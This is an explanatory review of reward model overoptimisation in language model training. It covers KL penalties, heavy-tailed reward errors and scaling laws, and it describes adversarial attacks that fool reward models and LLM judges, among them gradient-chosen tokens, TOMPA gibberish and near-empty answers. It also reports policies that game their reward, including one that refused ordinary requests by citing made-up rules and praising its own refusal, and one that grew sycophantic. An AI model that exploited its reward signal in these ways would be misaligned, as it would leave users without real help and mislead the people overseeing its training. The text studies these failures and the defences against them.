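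A test model trained on the other half of the data catches errors that come from the particular comparisons in the training model's half, but misses errors that both models learn. Suppose each model's score is the sum of true quality, an error shared by both models and an error specific to that model, all independent and normal with mean zero and equal variance. A response that scores 3 on the training model then has, on average, a quality of 1, a shared error of 1 and a model-specific error of 1. The test model gives it 2 on average, so the gap between the two scores is only half of the training model's overestimate.

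Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' failures may be correlated, and their data contains a likely example. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Both halves of the data would contain that preference, so both reward models could learn to give fake links the same high scores.

Another flaw came from the data on harmful requests, for which crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses. This taught the reward model what to avoid but very little about what a good reply looks like, and some early policies ended up recommending therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Both halves of such data would still have this gap if it were split in two.

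Human comparisons are a more direct check on true quality. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different points in training, and the policy had improved significantly less than the reward model's scores predicted. Part of this gap came from a mismatch between training and testing rather than from reward model error. During training the policy added one reply to an existing conversation, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with it. When the reward model scored those conversations instead, a good part of the gap disappeared.

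### When does a KL penalty protect the true reward?

Developers hope that the KL penalty will keep the policy close to responses that the reward model scores accurately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. A policy trained with the penalty converged at a smaller KL divergence, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalised policy at the same divergence. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

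Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a reason to keep the penalty strong. The best policy under a penalty of strength λ multiplies the starting probability of each response y by a factor that depends on its score:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

If the reward model overrates a response by 2, the error alone multiplies that response's weight by e² ≈ 7 when λ = 1, by about 55 when λ = 0.5 and by about 22,000 when λ = 0.2. The loss from using an imperfect reward model provably grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/λ.

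*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even a very strong KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Suppose the starting policy produces responses that score above s with probability 1/s³, and that these extreme scores are pure error. A new policy produces such responses with probability 10/s and is otherwise unchanged. Its average score is at least 10 higher, whatever s is. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about p log(p/q) − p, where q is the old probability of such a response and p is the new one. The table compares this with a light tail, where the old probability is e⁻ˢ.

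| s | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points of average reward with almost no KL divergence by producing a vastly overrated response once in 100,000 attempts. Its other responses are no better than before, so true quality hardly changes. With the light tail, the same gain still requires a KL divergence of about 10.

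This is consistent with the result of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. Their formula for the best policy requires the average of e^{r/λ} to be finite, and a heavy tail makes it infinite for every λ, so there is no best policy because another policy always scores higher. Kwa and colleagues prove only that bad policies with high reward and low KL divergence exist, and they think training is more likely to reach a large KL divergence than to find one of these policies. Capping the reward also prevents the problem, but this is a poor solution where extreme values are real, as in stock trading.

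To check whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

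If the errors are light-tailed and also independent of quality, a penalty does work: as it gets weaker, the best policy's true quality grows without limit. That leaves Gao and colleagues' falling curves to explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, and a case from one of their footnotes shows how that could happen. Quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses correctly, but adds a random error with standard deviation 2 to every response whose quality is between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Working out the average quality of the responses that score above a threshold gives:

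| Threshold | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.41 |

A mild threshold lets through many responses that really are good. But a response with a quality above 4 turns up once in about 32,000 draws, while an overrated mediocre response scores above 4 once in about 55. The mediocre ones crowd out the rest. (The footnote puts the eventual average at 0. It is actually 1, because the better mediocre responses need slightly less luck, but quality still never grows without limit.)

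True quality need not rise and then fall as a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point using an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions for steady improvement, hacking, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

### Do the 2022 curves hold for newer models?

Later experiments support the rise and fall in true quality better than they support the exact formulas. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

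Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report one of the clearest recent falls in true quality in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, using reward models that pick the better of two stories. Their gold reward model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained the policies with online direct preference optimisation, which repeatedly draws two responses from the current policy, has the reward model pick one, and makes the policy more likely to write it.

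Some of the reward models reasoned in writing before answering, and others answered at once. When the reward models and policies had four billion parameters, the policy trained on the reasoning model rose to a gold rating of 803 (on an Elo scale, as in chess), then fell to 501 by step 460. By then it was behind a policy that reached 542 with a reward model that had no special training for the task. The policy trained on the model that answered at once peaked at 961.

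The reasoning reward models were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but they produced the lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently. The gold reward model resembles the non-reasoning models in its training and also scores responses without reasoning first, so it may favour some of the same responses. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The drop from 803 to 501 is good evidence of overoptimisation relative to this gold model, but the ranking of the two methods is less certain.

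Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested whether fresh comparisons prevent true quality from falling in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons from the latest policy, retrained the reward model and trained a policy on it. A seven-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, especially when the reward model was retrained on all the data so far instead of only the newest. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

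Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. If α and β stay the same and k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, their formula gives an extra gold score of

$$\beta d \log k$$

The logarithm is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four, so each round adds less than the one before. The newer experiment's results are consistent with the direction of this prediction, though in practice retraining on more data would probably also change the coefficients.

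Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws is only about √(2 log 2pM) standard deviations above average. A larger KL budget can't make up for comparisons that nobody collected.

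The formula also suggests that the KL budget K should grow like the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, K can increase by log 10 ≈ 2.3, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many samples. The formula doesn't give a starting value for K, because p is unknown in practice.

They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the n up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the square root. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest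 dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-n and a calculated reweighting of existing responses, but didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning, which matters because the two kinds of optimisation behave differently. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with the largest reward gain theoretically possible for a given KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while three common training methods fell well short. This agrees with the 2022 finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that this maximum gain is exactly proportional to √KL when the rewards are normally distributed, which supports the rising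 part of the 2022 curves. The falling part has no equally general derivation, since it depends on which responses a particular reward model overrates.

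## How well do reward models withstand policies built to exploit them?

Ordinary training uncovers a reward model's mistakes only if the policy happens to encounter them. Researchers can also look for mistakes on purpose by training a policy, called an adversarial policy, to produce bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

To show that an attack has worked, the attacker needs both a high score and independent evidence that the output is bad, such as a mismatch with an answer key. The score alone isn't enough because good answers score highly too.

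### Why search on purpose?

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that standard evaluation of reinforcement learning agents can create a false sense of safety because random testing is poor at finding rare failures.

Ordinary training searches much harder than random testing, but it isn't designed to find the worst case. It starts from a sensible policy, usually penalizes moving away from that policy, and ends when the developers are happy with the results. An adversarial policy can be trained from any starting point and without these limits.

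One way to write down the worst case for a prompt $x$ is

$$E(x) = \max_{y\ \text{bad}} r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{good}})$$

which is the highest score of any bad response minus the score of a good one. Nobody can check every possible text, but each bad response that a search finds sets a lower bound. If a good answer scores 17 and a search finds nonsense that scores 40, then E is at least 23, and a better search can only raise that figure. A failed search doesn't set an upper bound, so a reward model that withstands one attack may still fall to the next.

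The term "adversarial policy" comes from games, where it has a different meaning. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used it for an opponent trained to beat one particular player. In one of the paper's games, a simulated humanoid has to run past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. A runner that couldn't see this blocker won 99% of the time. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1%, so the adversarial blocker's success came from a specific weakness found in training, not from strange behaviour alone.

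The target here is a reward model instead of a player, and no referee decides who won. The same lower-bound argument still applies, and Gleave and colleagues also use it.

The line between adversarial and ordinary policies isn't sharp. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, points out that every policy trained on a learned reward has an incentive to exploit it, because exploits raise the score. The policy doesn't need to be clever or malicious, since gradient descent can find exploits. Its success depends partly on what information it has about the reward model, which might be only a general idea of how the model works, or its scores, or its weights and code. Any policy in training already learns from the scores.

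### Three levels of attack on process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) put increasing pressure on three open process reward models for mathematics, which score each step of a solution. Two are Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that estimate at each step the chance that the solution will succeed. For these, the researchers used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. The third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score.

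| Attack | What the attacker can see | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edits | Nothing | Nothing |
| Optimised tokens | The reward model's weights | The average score of flawed solutions with the tokens added |
| Policy training | The reward model's scores | The score of the policy's own solutions |

For the fixed edits, GPT-4o rewrote existing solutions or the questions they answered. Four kinds of edit kept the meaning: rephrasing, adding words, cutting words and reordering. None of them changed the average score of either 7-billion-parameter model by more than 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other four broke the link between question and reasoning, or the reasoning itself, so the score should have dropped sharply:

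| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach the solution to a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

In one mismatched pair, a solution about a man's walk to work appears under a question about the length of a rope. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's model reliably penalised such pairs, usually by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly left the score unchanged. This seems inconsistent with their own averages, which show a larger drop for Qwen. Either way, both models missed some kinds of broken logic. Qwen's model also treated solutions with an unfounded assumption unevenly, removing almost the entire score from some and nothing from many others, which the averages don't show.

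The paper concludes that these models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen's model, which lowered its scores by 0.85 on average when the numbers no longer matched. The table better supports the conclusion that this model checks some things and not others.

#### Adding tokens to a wrong solution

Next, the researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. They used the reward model's gradients to choose tokens that would raise the average score of all eight when added to them. The solutions themselves stayed the same, so they were still wrong. Then they added the same tokens to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems that had played no part in the search:

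| Reward model | No tokens added | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The smallest model failed badly. 100 tokens tripled its score on new problems, even though they can't contain any reasoning about those problems, because the researchers chose them without using the problems. Similar sequences also scored well, so the high scores didn't depend on one exact sequence. By the researchers' measure, the region of high scores around the 100 tokens was about twice as large as the region around random tokens.

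The larger Skywork model's scores changed little and Qwen's model resisted the attack, but each set had only eight solutions, so this is weak evidence of robustness. The search also looks weak. It was meant to find the highest score, but on the solutions it was optimising, Qwen's score fell from 0.658 without added tokens to 0.437 with 100 of them, so it probably failed. The tokens for Qwen's model went between the question and the solution, where they may themselves have looked like a mistake.

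#### Training a policy on the scores

In the last test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve the AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. With Qwen's reward model, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

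The policy could hardly solve any of these problems to begin with, so bluffing was almost the only way to raise its score. The result shows that both reward models reward bluffing, but not that a policy able to solve the problems would also bluff, which would be worth testing.

To find out what the policy had learned from Skywork's model, the researchers rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's scored 0.641, and the rephrased ones scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared with the wording is

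$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Much of the other 57% may also be exploitation rather than better reasoning, because a solution can look elaborate however it is worded, and accuracy on the training problems had hardly moved. Some of the 43% drop could be damage done by the rephrasing itself, since the paper reports no matching test in which the untrained policy's solutions are rephrased. In the fixed edits, though, rephrasing lowered scores by only 0.02 on average (for the larger Skywork model), so such damage is probably a small part of the drop.

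That 0.02 also shows how misleading a fixed test can be. Rewording ordinary solutions hardly changes their scores, but training produced a writing style that raised scores by 0.17, because the policy could try many styles and keep whichever scored best.

Qwen's model resisted the token attack but failed completely when a policy was trained against it. The token attack had to leave the flawed solution in place. Because the model takes the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.2 unless the added tokens change the score of the second step. A policy writes the whole solution, so it can leave the bad step out. This policy left out all the steps and answered every problem with the same stock opening sentence, which contained no mathematics and therefore no mistake. Taking the lowest step score protects against a wrong step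 but doesn't reward progress toward an answer, and the token attack could not have revealed this.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The policies in those experiments still wrote ordinary language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores whole responses and ranked first on RewardBench 2. The attacker had access to the reward model's scores but not its weights.

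In the TOMPA method, a language model writes a response, a fixed table swaps its tokens for unrelated ones, and the reward model scores the garbled text. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise that score alone, with no KL penalty. Because of the swap, the output is bad by construction. Adv-RM, an earlier method that also trains a policy to attack reward models, restricts that policy to natural language.

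Zhang and colleagues tried two tables. One shuffles the vocabulary at random, and the other looks up one model's token numbers in another model's vocabulary. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real users and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. They counted an attack as successful if the response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Response | Average score | Success rate |
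|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| TOMPA, numbers from another vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The policy produced repeated scraps of computer code, punctuation and several languages, which scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

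The better attack outscores GPT-5 by an average of 26.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large implies a chance of about one in 260 billion that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer.

The random-token result shows that the reward model doesn't give high scores to all unfamiliar text. Shuffling the vocabulary doesn't explain the high scores on its own either, because before training the garbled text scored −18.15 on average and beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time. So only particular patterns get high scores, and finding them took optimisation, much as it took training to find a way of lying down that beat the runner. Testing the reward model on random gibberish would not have revealed this weakness.

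The experiment also shows that a top benchmark rank does not protect a reward model and that an attacker does not need its weights. The same two attacks succeeded 97.9% and 92.9% of the time on a second reward model, built on Qwen3. However, both models belong to the same series and may share training data, so a test on another developer's model would better show how widely the attacks work.

Nobody knows what the reward model is responding to. Truncated versions of the responses from the second table all scored below GPT-5's average at lengths up to 1,792 tokens. Going from 1,792 tokens to the full 2,048 raised the score from about 7 to above 30. A cap on length would have stopped this attack, but a policy trained under the cap might have found another.

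### Would a policy with a KL penalty ever write this?

A sensible starting policy is extremely unlikely to produce gibberish. If a KL penalty keeps real policies from producing it too, high scores for gibberish might be harmless.

The size of the protection follows roughly from the factor $e^{r/\lambda}$ by which the best policy under a penalty of strength λ reweights each response. Suppose the starting policy writes an exploit with probability $q$, and the exploit scores $\Delta r$ more than an ordinary response. The exploit takes over when $q\,e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$ exceeds 1, or

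$$\lambda < \frac{\Delta r}{\log(1/q)}$$

The best token sequence Kwa and colleagues found for the Starling reward model scored 1.9 points above the starting policy's average. Its $\log(1/q)$ was about 1,340 for 133 tokens, or 10 per token, so the policy would come to produce mainly this sequence only if λ were below 0.0014. TOMPA's gibberish scores far higher, with a gain of 26.3, but is also far longer. At 10 per token, 2,048 tokens give a $\log(1/q)$ of about 20,000, which puts the threshold at 0.0013. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because repetition makes later tokens easier to predict. Producing the gibberish only occasionally doesn't help, because that cuts the gain and the penalty in about the same proportion.

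So for long gibberish the objection seems right. A moderate KL penalty should keep a policy away from it.

But the same formula gives much less protection against an exploit that is short or sounds natural. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses is just a stock opening, so that $\log(1/q)$ is 9.2. If stopping there raises the score from 0.25 to 1, the exploit takes over at any λ below 0.08. That threshold is about 60 times higher than the one for gibberish, even though the exploit gains less than one point.

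The probability in that example is invented, but the exploit is real. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found it by accident when an ordinary training run collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept marking these answers correct even though it had been given the correct answer.

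Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such near-empty answers on other judges. On one set of general questions, the Qwen judge accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. A Qwen judge with a tenth of the parameters accepted 9.0%, so larger judges aren't always harder to fool. The KL divergence rose sharply during the training collapse, which suggests a strong enough KL penalty would have prevented it.

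#### Exploits that people can read

A longer exploit can also be readable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the large language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. They then used the smaller judges' scores for ordinary training of policies, with no adversarial aim.

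When policies were trained with judges that reason before they score, the gold judge's scores kept rising, and rose steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers then read more than 100 responses from one of these policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it was refusing users' requests. It cited a rule that it had made up to fit the request, then added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave 9 out of 9 to its refusal to write 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed.

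The judge's instructions already included a warning about text written to win a high score. Several rewrites of the instructions to counter this exact trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On a benchmark's creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 picked this policy's responses over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Policies trained from two other base models did not do as well there, so the result may depend on the base model.

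This case poses a problem for research on overoptimisation, where the usual warning sign is a gold score that falls while the training score rises. Here both scores rose while the responses became useless, and only reading the responses revealed this.

Liu and colleagues also tested KL penalties by training a policy against their largest non-reasoning judge, with no penalty and at four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. The gold score showed reward hacking in every case, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty gave no better gold score than stopping early. But these runs used a different judge from the one that rewarded refusals, and the refusing policy had trained without a penalty. So there is evidence that ordinary exploits survive a KL penalty and that training can find readable exploits that fool even strong judges, but no single run has yet shown both.

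#### Fresh labels and other people's text

Another reply to this worry is that people would notice the gibberish or the refusals and correct the reward model with fresh labels, as they did in the Atari games. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that such feedback helps, but notes that the policy may find exploits faster than people can label them, or may learn to fool people too. The first problem seems more pressing for the exploits described here, since none would fool an attentive reader. They are most dangerous when nobody is reading the outputs, as when a developer freezes the reward model or leaves all the judging to another AI system.

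A KL penalty also constrains only the policy being trained. When a reward model filters data or grades other systems, whoever supplies the text can submit anything, however improbable. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which trivial models got high scores on automatic benchmarks by outputting structured gibberish.

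## Does training on discovered exploits make a reward model robust?

When a search finds bad responses that a reward model scores highly, developers can turn them into training data. This is adversarial training, which repeats four steps:

1. Attack the reward model to find bad responses with high scores.
2. Pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and label the ordinary response as better.
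3. Retrain the reward model on the original comparisons plus the new pairs.
4. Attack the new reward model.

The main objection is that fixing the exploits one attack finds may do nothing about the ones it misses.

### Using another reward model in place of a judge

The second step needs evidence that a response is bad, and paying people to check every response is slow. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use another reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy to write responses that the target model scores highly and a comparison model scores badly. The attacking policy's reward is

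$$R_{\text{attack}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{target}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{comparison}} & \text{if } r_{\text{target}} > T(x) \\ r_{\text{target}} - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary responses to prompt x, and C is large enough that missing this threshold always earns less than passing it. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, with both models' scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

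With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the target model and −2 on the comparison model earns 1 + 20 = 21. A response that scores 3 on the target and 2 on the comparison model earns 3 − 20 = −17. Both models score this second response highly, so it may just be good. With weights like these, the attack mostly finds responses that the comparison model scores very low and the target scores above average.

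The attack worked on three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. This table shows how often human judges agreed that the higher-scoring response was the worse one, on 50 samples per method. For comparison, the last column uses a policy trained normally on the target reward model's scores, but for three times the training length that gave the best results.

| Target | Adv-RM | Ordinary policy, trained too long |
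|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

Each model had its own weakness. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model gave them to responses without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly to Skywork's model and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

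Bukharin and colleagues tested retraining on smaller reward models, with eight billion parameters. In a synthetic test with a gold reward model, the attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts before retraining. They added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. On reward models trained on a real preference dataset, the success rate fell with each round, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

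Retraining also delayed reward hacking. A policy trained on the retrained reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. But in the synthetic test, the best quality it reached was only slightly higher. Adv-RM therefore seems most useful to developers who don't know when to stop training. It takes roughly three times as much compute (672 GPU-hours instead of 224). The reward model's RewardBench score hardly changed (83.3 before, 84.0 after), so the benefit would not have been visible on that benchmark.

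Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits are too similar and that the reward model overfits to them. This also makes the attack's failure after two rounds harder to interpret. The failure shows that this attack could find no more exploits, but the attack can't find mistakes that the target and the comparison model share. They also didn't test the hardened models with a different kind of search, such as the one used in the later TOMPA attack.

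### Steering towards failures with the model's own scores

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) present REFORM, a method that searches for bad responses that the reward model scores too high and good responses that it scores too low. It doesn't require a comparison model.

To find the overrated bad ones, they train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each position in the text, they take the policy's five likeliest next tokens and choose the one with the highest value of

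$$r(x, \text{text so far} + \text{token}) + \alpha \log \pi(\text{token})$$

The second term, α times the token's log probability, keeps the text readable. Suppose one token brings the score to 2.0 but has a probability of 5%, and another brings it to 1.5 with a probability of 50%. With α = 0.1, the unlikely token ranks higher, at 1.70 to 1.43. With α = 0.5, the likely one ranks higher, at 1.15 to 0.50. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, the method starts from a policy trained on the correct labels and chooses tokens that lower the score.

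In one case, a badly misspelled answer about stealing someone's personal data scored 6.03. The two answers in the original pair scored 3.38 and 2.84.

Pathmanathan and Huang took the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently and searched for variants of the responses that reversed the ranking. They labelled these variants correctly, added them to the training set and retrained the model from scratch. Each pair can supply a variant of each response, so the training set grew by about 10%.

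They then had a language model edit test responses by adding padding, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling them. Robustness to these edits improved by 35–45% on average, although the retrained model did slightly worse on capitalisation. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, or 3 and 9 more mistakes in 512 pairs. Policies trained on the new reward model wrote about as readably as before, and Gemini rated them slightly less harmful.

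Mixing the failures into the full dataset mattered a great deal. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing reward model on the failures alone, its accuracy fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. A reward model can evidently learn to reject the exploits yet lose most of its ability to judge ordinary responses.

The robustness test used four fixed edits rather than a new search against the retrained model. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim universal robustness, and they note that generating every possible failure may be intractable.

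### Does training against one attack protect against another?

Testing whether this training makes a reward model robust requires training against some attacks and testing with others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) did this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* for reward models and for two kinds of search-engine model, which score how relevant a passage is to a query. All three can be checked for the same failure, in which a worse text outscores a better one.

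Most of the attacks on reward models repeatedly edit a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one or the attack reaches 512 steps. The edits can be crude changes to characters and words, token swaps chosen with the reward model's gradients, or word swaps that are plausible in context according to another language model. Another attack inserts an irrelevant sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score goes up.

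The defence against crude edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$w \cdot \max\left(0,\; r(\text{edited}) - r(\text{original})\right)^2$$

If an edit raises a response's score from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25w, but there is no penalty if the score falls. The table gives the attacks' success rates on a three-billion-parameter reward model after medium-strength training.

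| Trained against | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

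None of the training used plausible word swaps, so that column is the fairest test of the objection. After combined training, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, though the average number of steps rose from 49 to 83. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller budget would have made the models look more robust than they were. For example, an attack that stopped after 60 steps might have missed many of the remaining exploits.

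Training on paraphrases, which teaches the model to give reworded versions of a response similar scores, hardly helped. This seems to conflict with *reWordBench* (2025), which found that the same approach also improved robustness to quite different changes and roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one part of RewardBench. The most likely explanation is that *reWordBench* applies fixed transformations to the text, whereas Tamber and colleagues kept editing until an attack succeeded. Even on the easier *reWordBench* test, the benefit didn't extend to safety prompts, perhaps because *reWordBench* trained its model on data with no explicit safety examples.

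There is some evidence of broader transfer. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and a separate network to detect exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. However, exploitation also spread, as a policy trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic even though it was not rewarded for sycophancy.

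#### A worse fit and a better policy

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies on eight-billion-parameter reward models hardened by combined adversarial training at medium and high strength. The high-strength model fit held-out comparisons worse than a reward model with no adversarial training. Yet Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, preferred policies trained on the high-strength model to those trained on the unhardened one, by 46.5% to 42.5% with a weak KL penalty and 45.8% to 38.9% with a stronger one (the rest were ties). The preferred policies had also moved less from their starting point.

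A developer who chose between the two reward models by held-out loss would have picked the wrong one. The advantage is small, and the language model used as a judge could have been fooled, but both differences are statistically significant. The medium-strength reward model fitted the data better than either of those two, and the high-strength one didn't produce significantly better policies than it did. So the result is a reason to distrust held-out loss, but it doesn't justify hardening a reward model as much as possible.

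### Remedies that need no attacker

Another approach is to change the reward model so that it produces fewer extreme scores that a policy could exploit. The Bradley–Terry loss encourages extreme scores because widening the gap between the scores of a correctly ranked pair always lowers the loss. Such a pair adds 0.31 to the loss when its scores differ by 1, and only 0.007 when they differ by 5.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the growth in score gaps to the network's last layer. The score is the product of the size of the last layer's activity, the size of the weights that turn this activity into a score (the reward head), and how well the two line up. The weights hardly grew during training, so the wider gaps had to come from the activity's size and alignment. The size of the activity also shifted when the prompts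 or responses were unfamiliar.

Their remedy adds the square of the average score in each training batch to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{Bradley–Terry loss} + \lambda\,\bar{r}^{\,2}$$

If a batch contains the scores 3, 1, 2 and −2, the average is 1 and the penalty is λ. Subtracting 1 from every score removes the penalty without changing any comparison.

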